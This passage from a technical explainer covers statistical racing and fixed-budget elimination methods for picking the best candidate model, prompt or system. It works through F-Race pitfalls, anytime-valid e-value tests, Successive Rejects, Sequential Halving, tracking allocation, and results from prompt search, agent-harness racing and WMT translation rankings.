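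Their experiments show that such mistakes happen. They took every configuration from races that irace had used to tune an optimization algorithm on 24 test functions, and ran each one another 200 times. On some of the harder functions, even the best of irace's final choices was at least 10% worse than the best configuration it had tried. They report some losses above 20%.

Rare failures explain part of this. On one of the functions, every configuration had some runs that ended very badly, and a configuration that happened to have none during the comparison looked much better than it was. A candidate that fails badly on 2% of items has a 36% chance of having no such failure in 50 items. So the argument that wrong drops do little harm holds when all candidates have similar, moderate errors, but fails when a few rare errors account for most of the difference in quality.

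A tester who leaves out the corrections gives up the guarantee that the best candidate will survive the race with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A Hoeffding race has that guarantee if its error level is properly divided and the scores have a known range. F-Race lacks it, and also doesn't guarantee that the winner is within a stated margin of the best candidate. The case for F-Race is based on experiments like the one in 2002, where it did about as well as full testing on one problem.

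### How other candidates change the ranks

The score of A minus the score of B on an item doesn't depend on C and D, but the difference between their ranks does. Suppose four candidates have run on ten items, with these ranks:

| Candidate | Rank on seven items | Rank on three items | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 37 |

A beats B on seven of ten items, each time by one rank. On the other three, C and D come between them, so A ranks three places below B. B's rank sum is therefore better by 2, and B leads the race.

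In this example, F-Race would soon correct the ranking. The critical difference is about 8.9, so the tester drops C and D and keeps A. With only A and B left, their rank sums become 13 and 17, and A takes the lead. The outcome would be worse if the tester waited much longer before the first test. After 200 items in the same proportions, A would trail B by 40, more than the critical difference of about 36, and the tester would drop A even though it had beaten B on 140 of the 200 items.

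The ranks in this example have some justification, because falling behind C and D as well as B may mean that A's losses were large and that B has the better average. But that depends on where C and D happen to lie, and the tester can look at the scores directly. With pass/fail scores, the lead can't switch between A and B in this way, because the difference in rank between a pass and a fail is always the same.

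Benavoli and colleagues give three examples of how the result of comparing two candidates can change depending on which other candidates are included. The test in these examples compares the difference between two candidates' average ranks with a critical difference that depends only on the numbers of candidates and datasets. In the first example, A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets, by the same amounts, so they show no difference when compared alone. When three more candidates are added, the average ranks of A and B become 2 and 3.5, and the difference is significant under the test.

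In the second example, one of the two candidates, A and B, is better than the other. The sign test detects this in 94% of simulated experiments. When three candidates with very different scores are added, the rank test detects it in only 4.6%, because the extra candidates more than double the critical difference without widening the gap between A and B.

F-Race errs in the opposite direction when the weak candidates always finish last. Its critical difference then shrinks, so it can drop a runner-up that is as good as the leader.

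In the third example, Benavoli and colleagues compared the same two real classifiers on 54 datasets, alongside every possible pair from five others. The rank test found a significant difference between the two with seven of the ten pairs and none with the other three, although their accuracies never changed.

They recommend direct paired tests, which use only the scores of the two candidates being compared. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test usually detects more differences than the sign test, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre, which the sign test doesn't. Both tests still need a correction for the number of comparisons, so a race that uses them loses the rapid early drops that F-Race gets from pooling all the candidates' results. With ten candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the sign test can't drop a candidate until the leader has beaten it on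 nine items in a row, not counting ties.

### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

With planned looks, the tester must decide the number of looks in advance. *Anytime-valid* methods remove this requirement, so the tester can look after every item, stop at any point, or extend the race if more money becomes available. These methods treat evidence as the winnings from a bet.

To test whether A is better than B, the tester starts with the null hypothesis that A wins at most half of the decisive items. Suppose a gambler has 1 dollar and, before each decisive item, bets half of her current money on A at even odds. A win multiplies her money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidates are equally good, these multipliers average 1, so she can expect to break even. If B is better, she can expect to lose money. A large fortune is therefore evidence that A is better.

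Now suppose she stops as soon as she has 20 dollars. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average amount she ends up with is at most 1 dollar. If she reaches 20 dollars with probability p, that average is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. This limit holds however long the game lasts and however often she counts her money. The tester can therefore drop B whenever her total reaches 20 dollars, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

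Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, define an *e-value* as a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's money is an e-value at any moment when she might stop, and its whole history is an *e-process*. To get intervals, the tester bets separately against each possible value of the true difference between A and B, and keeps the values for which the money has not yet reached 20. This produces a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% probability that they all contain the true difference. The tester drops B when the whole interval favours A.

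The two candidates with 80% and 76% correct answers show how many more items this requires. After 200 items, the expected record was ten wins to two, which was enough to end the race under F-Race. The gambler would have 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² = 14.4 dollars, so the race would continue. One more win would bring her to 21.6 dollars and end it. The better candidate wins alone on one item in 20, so that win would take about 20 more items on average.

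The best bet size depends on how often A wins the decisive items. If A wins five out of six, betting half of the money works well, although two-thirds would be slightly better. If A wins only 55%, betting half loses money in the long run even though A is the better candidate, and the best bet is a tenth. Nobody knows the right amount beforehand, so practical methods either adjust the bet using earlier results or divide the starting money among many bets of different sizes.

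For normally distributed differences with standard deviation σ, dividing the money in this way gives a simple rule. The tester drops B when A's total lead after n items exceeds

$$\sigma\sqrt{(n+\rho)\,\ln\frac{n+\rho}{\rho\,\alpha^2}}$$

where α is the permitted risk and ρ is a number that the tester fixes in advance, which determines when the rule is most sensitive. Setting ρ to 60 makes it most sensitive at around 500 items. The following table compares the lead that different methods require at item 500, each with an overall risk of 5%:

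| When the tester looks | Lead required, in standard errors | Items needed, relative to one look |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.96 | 1 |
| Ten times, at Pocock's level | 2.56 | 1.7 |
| After every item, with a confidence sequence | 3.04 | 2.4 |
| After every item, dividing 5% by 500 | 3.89 | 3.9 |

Checking after every item takes 2.4 times as many items as a single planned check when the gap is so small that it only shows at the end. Large gaps reach the threshold much earlier, whereas a single check planned for item 500 always uses all 500 items. So a race with a few close contenders and many weak candidates loses less efficiency than the table suggests.

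The threshold must be higher when there are more than two candidates. With ten, any of nine rivals could wrongly eliminate the best, so the tester needs winnings of 9 × 20 = 180 before dropping anyone. The best candidate then survives the whole race with at least 95% probability, a guarantee that F-Race lacks. For two candidates like those at 80% and 76%, raising the threshold from 20 to 180 increases the average number of items needed to drop the weaker one from roughly 200 to 360, even with the ideal bet. *Sequential model confidence sets* applies e-processes to many candidates in a similar way.

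### The winner's score is too high

A candidate wins partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky on the items in the race, so its score overstates its quality. This is called the *winner's curse*. Suppose ten candidates all have a true score of 80% and each runs on 500 items. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average. Candidates that run on the same items share some of their luck, which makes the overstatement smaller. Vermetten and colleagues measured the overstatement for the configurations with the best average over a limited number of runs. It was large on almost all of their 24 functions, and on some it was still large after 50 runs.

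An ordinary confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues describe a scientist who tests several vaccines and reports intervals only for those that appear to work. If none of them works, every interval she reports is wrong, because she selected it for excluding zero. Confidence sequences also need an adjustment after selection. Xu and colleagues prove that a simple adjustment is enough for intervals built from e-values. A tester who reports on one candidate out of ten uses a 99.5% interval instead of a 95% one. This makes a Hoeffding interval about 27% wider but leaves it centred on the inflated score.

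Maron and Moore advise testing the winner again on unused items, which solves the problem because the new score is unbiased. The irace package has an option to run the final configurations on a separate test set. With 1,000 new items, the score of a candidate at 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, and only the winner has to run on them. The tester must choose the winner before this test. If the tester runs several finalists on the new items and then picks the one with the highest score, that score is inflated too.

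## How does racing compare with eliminating candidates on a fixed schedule?

A tester can also set the elimination schedule before testing begins. After a set number of items, the tester drops the worst candidate, or the worse half, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. The tester therefore knows the total number of evaluations from the start, and repeated testing can't cause false alarms because there are no significance tests. However, the tester may drop a good candidate on weak evidence, and must keep evaluating a hopeless one until a scheduled cut removes it.

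Most of the theory of such schedules uses gambling terms. A candidate is an *arm*, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. The task, *best-arm identification*, is to use a limited number of pulls to find the machine that pays best.

### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

Theorists distinguish two goals. In the *fixed-confidence* setting, the tester chooses an acceptable chance of error, say 5%, and tries to reach it with as few evaluations as possible. In the *fixed-budget* setting, the tester chooses the number of evaluations and tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice.

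University of Washington's *Lecture 4* describes a typical fixed-confidence method, Successive Elimination. It runs all surviving candidates, removes those whose averages fall outside an anytime-valid interval around the best average, and stops when one is left. This is essentially a Hoeffding race with no limit on the number of items. Its error rate has a proven upper bound, but it can run for a very long time if two candidates are nearly equal.

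F-Race drops candidates based on evidence, like a fixed-confidence method, but stops when the budget runs out, like a fixed-budget method. Several candidates often survive, as they did in the 2002 experiment, and the final choice among them comes without a stated probability of error.

Under fixed confidence, some methods are close to the best possible on every problem once the permitted error is very small. Khair and Komiyama (2026) explain in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* that no such method exists for a fixed budget, where doing very well on one pattern of gaps means doing worse on another. Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2026) write in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* that a method that is ideal for fixed confidence can do arbitrarily badly on a fixed budget.

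### Successive Rejects

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed the simplest schedule, Successive Rejects. With K candidates there are K − 1 phases, and at the end of each the tester drops the candidate with the worst average over all items so far. For a budget of T evaluations, the phase with s candidates ends when each of them has run on

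$$n_s = \frac{T-K}{s\,L}, \qquad L = \frac12 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1K$$

items, rounded up. The number L makes the total fit the budget.

With 16 candidates and 1,600 evaluations, equal testing would run each candidate on 100 items, and L is 2.88. The schedule drops the first candidate once each has run on 35 items, and the second at 37. When eight remain, it drops the next at 69 items. The last two run on 275 items each, and the total is 1,590 evaluations.

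The same paper proposed a rival method that always runs the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate. To use it well, the tester must set a parameter according to the problem's difficulty, which Audibert and colleagues note nobody can observe. Successive Rejects needs only K and T as inputs.

### Sequential Halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, treated both settings and gave an algorithm for each. Their fixed-budget algorithm, Sequential Halving, divides the budget equally among log₂K rounds (rounded up) and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one. For 16 candidates and 1,600 evaluations, that makes four rounds of 400:

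| Round | Candidates | New items for each | Items so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 |

The early rounds are short, but eliminating the best candidate takes more errors in them than in later rounds. The best candidate is eliminated in the first round only if at least eight rivals beat it, in the second only if at least four do, in the third only if at least two do, and in the last only if its one remaining rival does.

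The two finalists run on 375 items each, but the original algorithm ranks candidates on the current round's items alone, so the final decision uses only 200 of each finalist's scores. Starting afresh each round simplifies the mathematics, because the new scores don't depend on the luck that helped a candidate advance. However, it wastes data already collected. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) uses a variant that keeps every observation.

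All 400 evaluations in a round can run at the same time, which suits models spread over many processors. When the hardware fixes the batch size, the rounds have to fit that size. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) addresses this problem.

*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that under Sequential Halving, a fixed elimination schedule, each candidate's average score is, in expectation, below its true value. A candidate that starts with bad luck is dropped before its average can recover, while one that starts with good luck is scored on more items, which pull its average back down. The recorded scores of dropped candidates therefore understate their quality.

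### What the extra items are worth

Suppose the best of the 16 candidates passes 80% of items, the runner-up 78% and the other 14 only 60%. The weak candidates are almost always eliminated before the end, so the result depends on the comparison between the top two. The following table gives the approximate chance that the runner-up comes out ahead. In the last column, the two run on the same items, with 4% passed only by the best candidate and 2% only by the runner-up.

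| Method | Items for each of the top two | Wrong, separate items | Wrong, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing | 100 | 36% | 21% |
| Sequential Halving, last round only | 200 | 31% | 12% |
| Successive Rejects | 275 | 28% | 9% |
| Sequential Halving, all scores kept | 375 | 25% | 6% |
| Whole budget on the top two | 800 | 16% | 1% |

Testing the candidates on the same items helps more here than the choice of schedule. Giving every candidate the same number of shared items leads to the wrong choice less often than either elimination method does with separate items. This benefit requires no special statistical test, because the difference between two candidates' averages on the same items equals the average of their item-by-item differences. Most of the theory assumes separate, independent scores, so it doesn't account for this gain.

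### Two measures of difficulty

How much elimination can save depends on the gaps. Write $\Delta_{(k)}$ for the gap between the best candidate and the one ranked k-th. By convention, the best candidate's own gap $\Delta_{(1)}$ is its lead over the runner-up, so it equals $\Delta_{(2)}$. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018), in *Best of both worlds*, use two measures that go back to the 2010 paper:

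$$H_{\text{UNIF}} = \frac{K}{\Delta_{(1)}^2}, \qquad H_{\text{SR}} = \max_{k}\frac{k}{\Delta_{(k)}^2}$$

H_UNIF and H_SR both use the rule of thumb, recalled by Audibert and colleagues, that it takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples to tell apart two averages that differ by Δ. H_UNIF is the number of evaluations needed if all K candidates run for as long as the closest pair requires. H_SR applies if the tester can drop the k-th candidate once it has run on about $1/\Delta_{(k)}^2$ items. By then k candidates have each run on that many items, for a total of about $k/\Delta_{(k)}^2$ evaluations, and H_SR is the largest of these totals.

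In the example, the runner-up is 0.02 behind the best candidate and the rest are 0.20 behind. H_UNIF is 16/0.0004 = 40,000. For H_SR, the runner-up gives 2/0.0004 = 5,000 and the last candidate gives 16/0.04 = 400, so the maximum is 5,000. H_UNIF is therefore eight times H_SR, the same ratio as 800 items to 100 in the table. A tester who knew from the start which two candidates mattered would gain this factor of eight.

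Successive Rejects gets only part of this gain, 275 items instead of 800, because its schedule must work for every possible pattern of gaps. By the definition of H_SR, the candidate ranked s-th needs at most H_SR/s items before it can be eliminated. The schedule also allots items in proportion to 1/s, so a budget of about L times H_SR is enough at every phase, whichever one is hardest.

The extra factor L, which grows like the logarithm of K, arises because the tester does not know the gaps. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, prove that unless the tester has a good idea of the difficulty H beforehand, every fixed-budget method has some problem on which its error is at least of the order of exp(−T/(H log K)). Many researchers had expected exp(−T/H) to be achievable, since the fixed-confidence setting has no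 such extra factor.

The gain, as measured here, disappears when all the gaps are equal, because every rival then takes the same number of items to rule out. If the 15 rivals are all 0.02 behind, the last candidate contributes 16/0.0004 to H_SR, so both measures equal 40,000. But the *simple regret*, the average difference between the best candidate's true score and that of the chosen one, then can't exceed 0.02, even if the tester picks at random.

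When there are more candidates, a tester may likewise accept one close to the best. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, point out that the standard guarantee for Sequential Halving gives no useful bound when all gaps are equal and the budget is well below K/Δ². They prove better guarantees for finding a good candidate, and in some cases the required number of evaluations doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

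These measures are better for comparing methods than for planning a budget. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that if the tester picks a candidate at random for each evaluation, the chance of error is at most K exp(−3T/(28 H_UNIF)). In the first example, this bound falls to 5% after about 2.2 million evaluations, whereas a direct calculation for equal testing on separate items gives about 36,000. The bound is loose partly because it also covers scores that an opponent has arranged in advance.

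### A later schedule

Khair and Komiyama asked whether Successive Rejects uses the best item counts. The best candidate is eliminated in a phase only if it does worse than every other survivor. That is much less likely with 15 rivals than with one, so early phases can be shorter than in the 2010 schedule. Their version, H₁-SR, sets the number of items in proportion to 2s/(s − 1)², where s is the number of surviving candidates. With 16 candidates and 1,600 evaluations, the first candidate is eliminated after 17 items instead of 35, and the finalists run on 460 items each instead of 275. On shared items, that would cut the chance of a wrong final choice in the example from 9% to 4%.

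They measured difficulty by H₁, the sum of 1/Δ² over all inferior candidates. For 16 candidates, their schedule needs about 40% fewer evaluations than the original for the same worst-case error rate in the long run, and for very large fields it needs a quarter as many.

In simulations of 12 problems, the new schedule did significantly better than the original on nine and worse on one, with no clear difference on the other two. On a problem built from the ratings of 31 films, it chose wrongly in 18.3% of runs, compared with 24.9% for the original. It did worse on a problem with 40 candidates, where its error rate was 15.9%, compared with 5.0% for the original. There it made the first elimination after 27 items instead of 53, and the evaluations saved for the final round could not help a candidate that had already been eliminated.

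### When the budget may change

A tester who follows these schedules must know the budget in advance. If the budget grows later, the tester will have eliminated candidates on fewer scores than the larger budget allowed, and cannot reverse those decisions. The usual solution is to run the whole schedule on a small budget and then start again with twice as much, discarding the earlier scores. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a less wasteful version, Anytime Sequential Halving, which repeats the shortest possible complete run and carries all the earlier scores into each new run.

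Almost Tracking, the method of Komiyama and colleagues, needs no budget, drops nobody and keeps all scores. At any moment it calculates what share of the evaluations each candidate ought to have had, judging by the averages so far. If $\Delta_i$ is the observed gap between candidate i and the leader, then the share is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2\,H_i}, \qquad H_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{(\Delta_i+\Delta_j)^2}$$

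and the leader gets the same share as its closest rival. The idea is to imagine that candidate i is really as far above the leader as it now appears to be below. H_i is the difficulty of that imagined problem, and $\Delta_i^2$ reflects how misleading the scores would have to be. A candidate for which the product is small could still plausibly be the best, so it gets more evaluations.

If the observed gaps in the example match the true ones, the top two candidates should each get 19.7% of the 1,600 evaluations (about 315), and the others 4.3% each (about 69). Together, the weak candidates use more than half the budget, in case a good candidate has an unlucky start.

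A simpler version, Simple Tracking, always runs the candidate furthest below its share. Almost Tracking divides each batch of runs among all candidates below their shares, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the error. Komiyama and colleagues recommend Simple Tracking for most practical uses.

The comparison used ten simulated problems with 40 candidates each. The table gives each method's rate on its worst problem, adjusted for difficulty using H₁. Doubling the rate halves the budget needed for the same small error.

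| Method | Budget known in advance? | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successive Rejects | Yes | 0.456 |
| Sequential Halving | Yes | 0.222 |
| Successive Rejects with restarts | No | 0.234 |
| Sequential Halving with restarts | No | 0.114 |
| Simple Tracking | No | 0.537 |
| Almost Tracking | No | 0.509 |

Komiyama and colleagues attribute Sequential Halving's poor result to the scores it discards after every round. Tracking's advantage over Successive Rejects depends on whether H₁ or H_SR is used as the measure. With H_SR, the rates are practically equal, at 0.256 for Successive Rejects, 0.260 for Simple Tracking and 0.255 for Almost Tracking.

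The simulated scores were also independent between candidates. When candidates share items, tracking loses some of the benefit of blocks because it runs some candidates more times than others. A tester can recover part of that benefit by giving every candidate the items in the same order, so that any two candidates can be compared on every item the less-tested one has received.

### The cost of a guarantee

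Fixed-confidence methods stop only when the evidence meets a chosen standard, and with real models this can take a long time. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, calculated the cost for 34 image classifiers whose two best members differ by 1.6 percentage points. Each evaluation scores one classifier on one randomly drawn image. A method that keeps its error below δ on every problem needs, on average, at least

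$$3{,}481 \times (1-2\delta)\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

evaluations here. The first number, the *characteristic time*, depends only on the classifiers' accuracies. At a permitted error of 10%, the limit is about 6,100 evaluations.

Balsubramani then ran two adaptive methods that have a proven limit on the chance of choosing the wrong candidate. Track-and-Stop adjusts its testing towards the ideal share of evaluations for each candidate, and T3C repeatedly tests the current favourite against its closest challenger. With the limit set at 10%, they needed 9 to 15 times the theoretical minimum number of evaluations, both on these classifiers and on a set of 11 language models. For the classifiers, that means at least 55,000 evaluations, enough to run all 34 on about 1,600 images each. Testing the candidates in turn until the same stopping rule was met took even more.

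Most of the excess came from the stopping rule. Its proof requires so much evidence that the estimated chance of error was at most a few millionths of the permitted risk, even in the most confusing alternative problem. A looser rule in common use has no proof, but its error rate stayed within the permitted level in these tests. Across all the rules and settings, only one of 19,999 completed runs chose the wrong candidate. The looser rule could still be slow, and one run on the classifiers was undecided after about 825,000 evaluations.

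These figures assume that each classifier is tested on separate images, so using blocks could reduce them considerably. They still show why a tester with a few thousand evaluations can rarely expect a proven 90% guarantee when the top two classifiers are less than two points apart.

### Which method to choose

Sequential Halving with all scores kept is the easiest choice when the budget is firm and the tester must name one model at the end. It needs no significance level or minimum number of items, and the tester can book the computing time in advance. The later version of Successive Rejects suits cases with two or three close contenders, but it is riskier if single items can change the averages a lot, because its first eliminations rest on few items. Simple Tracking is better if someone may cut or extend the budget midway. Fixed confidence is worth using when a wrong choice would have serious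 consequences and the tester can keep evaluating until the evidence suffices.

F-Race is most useful when many candidates are much weaker than the leader, because it can drop them all at once instead of waiting for the schedule. In the example, it would typically need around 40 items to detect a 20-point gap. If it dropped all 14 weak candidates at that point, it would have used 640 evaluations, and the top two could each run on 520 items in total, compared with 375 under Sequential Halving. If all 15 rivals were two points behind, however, F-Race would drop few of them, and each candidate would run on little more than 100 items.

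A tester can guard against this by combining the two methods. F-Race drops candidates whenever the evidence is strong enough, and the halving schedule limits the number remaining to eight after 25 items, four after 75 and two after 175. If more remain at one of these points, the tester also drops those with the worst averages until the limit is met. The total then can't exceed 1,600 evaluations, and any that F-Race saves go to the finalists. The combination still has F-Race's risk of false alarms, so it also needs the stricter significance levels for repeated looks.

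## What has early elimination saved when the candidates are language models or prompts?

In tests with prompts and language-model agents, early elimination has cut the number of evaluations by about half compared with running every candidate on every item. But a tester could also save half by giving every candidate half as many items. Few studies make the fairer comparison, between early elimination and equal testing on the same budget. Most studies also combine elimination with a method for generating new candidates, so a good final result doesn't prove that the elimination helped.

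### Racing prompts

A prompt is the text a model receives with each request, and small changes in wording can alter the model's accuracy a lot. Zehle and colleagues built CAPO to search for good prompts cheaply. It keeps ten prompts at a time. In each round, a language model combines and rewrites some of them into four new ones, and a race among all 14 determines which ten to keep.

The races use 300 items in ten batches of 30. After each batch, CAPO compares the prompts using paired t-tests at a lenient significance level of 20%, without correcting for the number of tests. It drops any prompt that more than ten others significantly beat. The race ends once ten prompts are left. If more than ten survive all the batches, CAPO keeps the ten with the best averages. It also stores every score, so a prompt that survives into later rounds doesn't have to run on the same items again.

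Zehle and colleagues tested CAPO on five datasets with three models, and gave each run a budget of 5 million input tokens (words or parts of words). Evaluating prompts used 97% of these tokens, and rewriting them used 3%. On average, racing saved 44% of the evaluations that full testing of the same prompts would have taken, so the average prompt ran on about 165 of the 300 items. They ran the races, but calculated the number of evaluations for full testing from the number of prompts the races produced.

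The experimenters also ran CAPO without racing on two datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, the budget allowed about 19 rounds without racing and more than 70 with it. The extra rounds did not improve final accuracy, which was 89.2% without racing and 88.8% with it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 75.0% without racing and 73.7% with it. These differences are within one standard deviation over three runs, so they may be due to chance. Racing did produce fairly good prompts after far fewer tokens, which helps a tester who has to stop early.

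The CAPO experiments did not compare racing with testing every prompt on the same, smaller number of items. A version of CAPO that ran every prompt on 165 items would have used about as much computation as the races and might have done as well.

The significance level had little effect on the final result, with levels of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% all giving accuracies within one standard deviation of each other. At 50%, however, the prompts for AG News did not improve from round to round, which Zehle and colleagues attribute to the loss of good prompts.

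The order of the items may matter too. By default, every race starts with the same batch, so a prompt that happens to suit those 30 items has an advantage each time. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.6% on AG News and from 73.7% to 76.7% on GSM8K when the batches were shuffled, though chance could explain these gains. Shuffling requires more evaluations because CAPO can reuse fewer stored scores.

### Racing agents

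An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and its *harness* is the set of instructions, tools and control software around the model. Testing a harness is slow because one evaluation may involve a long programming job. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes Successive Scale Racing, which improves a harness over several rounds. In each round, a language model studies records of how the current harness, the *parent*, handled its tasks and writes several modified versions, the *children*, each based on a different share of the records. The children race on shared batches of tasks, and after each batch the method drops a fixed number of those with the lowest average scores. The schedule resembles Sequential Halving and uses no significance test.

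To test the elimination separately, Liu and colleagues ran a parent harness and its 12 children twice on each of 160 programming tasks. They then replayed the race on the 4,160 stored results, with the tasks in three different orders. With 40% of the evaluations, the race chose harnesses that averaged 65.3% over the full set of results, compared with 65.7% for the best of the 12 children. Raising the budget to 60% brought no further gain.

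Liu and colleagues describe this as a saving of 60%, but equal testing on 40% of the tasks would save just as much. Their comparison of the two methods is more informative, because racing chose better harnesses than equal testing at every budget they tried, from 20% to 60%. The CAPO study did not include this comparison. However, the result comes from one group of related harnesses, and if they were all about equally good, even a random choice would have come close to the best.

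The replay also measures only how well a race finds the harness that would score best in full testing. With 160 tasks, an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of nearly four points, so the harness that scored best in the stored results may not be the best on new tasks.

Elimination saved much less in the main experiments, where a parent usually had four children. All five ran twice on a first batch of 20 tasks, which took 200 evaluations. Two children were then eliminated, and the remaining three candidates ran twice on a second batch of 20 tasks, which took 120. Running all five on both batches would have taken 400 evaluations instead of 320, so elimination saved a fifth.

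The complete method raised the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a set of programming tasks, from 57.7% to 65.7%. The best competing method reached 62.7%. These figures combine the effects of racing and of choosing which records to learn from. Liu and colleagues used the same race each time they compared ways of choosing records, so those experiments provide no further evidence about elimination.

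### Giving more tests to the leaders

Human judgments are often the most expensive evaluations. Each year, the translation competition WMT asks people to score the output of many systems. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to collect more of these judgments for the leading systems without dropping the others.

Their method first scores every system on the same five items. It then repeatedly picks a system at random, with probability inversely proportional to its current rank, and scores it on the next item in a fixed order. With 15 systems, the leader gets 30% of the remaining evaluations, the second 15% and the last 2%. If the total budget is 1,500 evaluations and the ranks never change, the leader runs on about 430 items, the runner-up on 220 and the last system on 34, compared with 100 each under equal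 testing. In practice the ranks change, and a good system that starts badly can recover because the method never eliminates any system.

The 1/rank rule follows from how much the tester cares about each place in the ranking. Write $\omega_m$ for the importance of system m, $n_m$ for its number of evaluations and σ² for the variance of a single score, which the derivation assumes to be the same for every system. The tester wants to minimize the weighted uncertainty of the averages,

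$$\sum_m \omega_m \frac{\sigma^2}{n_m}$$

for a fixed total number of evaluations. At the best allocation, moving one evaluation from one system to another makes no difference, so $\omega_m/n_m^2$ must be the same for all of them. Each $n_m$ is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\omega_m}$. Zouhar and colleagues set the importance to 1/rank², and its square root is 1/rank.

This calculation ignores the gaps between systems. If the leader is far ahead, the rule still gives it 30% of the evaluations, even though its place is no longer in doubt. A second method, confusion minimization, chooses the system whose next score would most reduce uncertainty about the ranking, again giving more weight to the top places. The two methods did equally well in the experiments.

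Zouhar and colleagues tested the methods by replaying human scores from 37 WMT comparisons from 2023 to 2025, which averaged 15 systems and 570 items each. They treated the ranking from the complete data as correct and checked how closely each method reproduced it on smaller budgets. Their main measure, a weighted version of Kendall's τ, equals 1 when every pair of systems is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. A pair's weight is the product of its two systems' importance. With 15 systems, the pair formed by the top two accounts for about 35% of the total weight.

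| Method | Weighted τ | Ordinary τ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal testing | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Sampling by 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Confusion minimization | 0.950 | 0.881 |
| Successive Rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| Sequential Halving | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Dropping the worst system when a test is significant | 0.931 | 0.898 |

Sampling by 1/rank instead of testing all systems equally reduces the misordered share of the weight from 3.8% to about 2.5%. It also makes the order among the other systems slightly worse, which lowers the ordinary τ because that measure counts all pairs equally. Zouhar and colleagues don't convert the gain into a percentage of evaluations saved. Successive Rejects achieved almost the same gain, so the choice between fixed elimination and sampling by rank mattered little here.

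The last method in the table is the closest to a race, and it improved the weighted score least. This is not strong evidence against racing, because the method compares the worst system with the second worst instead of with the leader. If those two are nearly equal, it keeps testing both even when each is clearly worse than the best, whereas F-Race would drop them sooner.

All these figures come from stored scores, so no method could run a system on more items than the original competition used. People may judge differently when a method chooses items for them live. Zouhar and colleagues warn that judges may become stricter as they see a larger share of good translations, so the same translation would get a lower score late in the competition than early on. According to the paper, WMT has already used this kind of sampling for its 2026 human evaluation.

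### Comparing systems tested on different items

When the leading systems are tested on more items than the rest, a system can look better only because its items were easier. Ordinary races avoid this problem by testing all survivors on the same items.

Suppose system A scores 90, 80, 50 and 40 on four items, and system B has run only on the first two, scoring 85 and 75. B's average is 80 and A's is 65, although A scored higher on both items they share.

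Zouhar and colleagues correct for this with an additive model. The score of system m on item x is

$$r_{x,m} = q_m + d_x + \varepsilon_{x,m}$$

where $q_m$ is the quality of the system, $d_x$ describes the item (high for easy items, low for hard ones) and ε is random error. The tester chooses the values of q and d that fit the known scores best, uses them to predict the missing scores, and then averages every system over all items. In the example, B is 5 points worse than A on each shared item. The model therefore predicts 45 and 35 for B on the other two, which gives B an average of 60, below A's 65.

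This extends the idea of blocks to incomplete data. With two systems, the estimated difference in quality is the average difference on the items they share. With more systems, the model can also use indirect comparisons. If A and B each share items with C, their results against C help to estimate the difference between A and B.

The correction makes almost no difference when the items come in random order, because each system then gets items of about the same average difficulty. Sampling by 1/rank scored 0.951 without the correction and 0.950 with it. The correction matters when the tester sorts the items. With the easiest items first, systems that had run on few items had inflated averages, and sampling by 1/rank scored 0.849, worse than equal testing at 0.873. The additive model raised sampling by 1/rank to 0.903 and Successive Rejects from 0.749 to 0.912.

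Choosing which items to test can save nearly as much as choosing which systems to test. Zouhar and colleagues used automatic translation metrics to estimate how difficult each item was, and also estimated how long people would need to judge it. They then started with the items that were hardest relative to their judging time. When all systems were tested equally, this raised the score from 0.924 to 0.942. Combining this ordering with sampling by 1/rank and the additive model gave 0.962, the best result of any realistic method in these tests.

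The additive model assumes a difficult item lowers every system's score by the same amount. That can't be exactly true of pass/fail scores, because systems of different ability can all pass an easy item and get the same score. The assumption also fails if one system is unusually good at a particular kind of item. A tester who suspects this should make sure the finalists have run on the same items and compare them directly.

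Some tasks have no absolute score, so judges say which of two answers they prefer. Ten systems make 45 possible pairs, and the tester has to choose which to compare. Zouhar and colleagues describe methods that prioritise the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. But most of these methods are designed to rank all the systems, so they may use votes to determine which of two weak systems is better.

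### Replacing the version in use

Often the question is whether a new candidate should replace one already in use. Successive Scale Racing keeps the parent harness in the race to the end, whatever its score. The best surviving child replaces the parent only if the child's average is strictly higher on the tasks both have run on.

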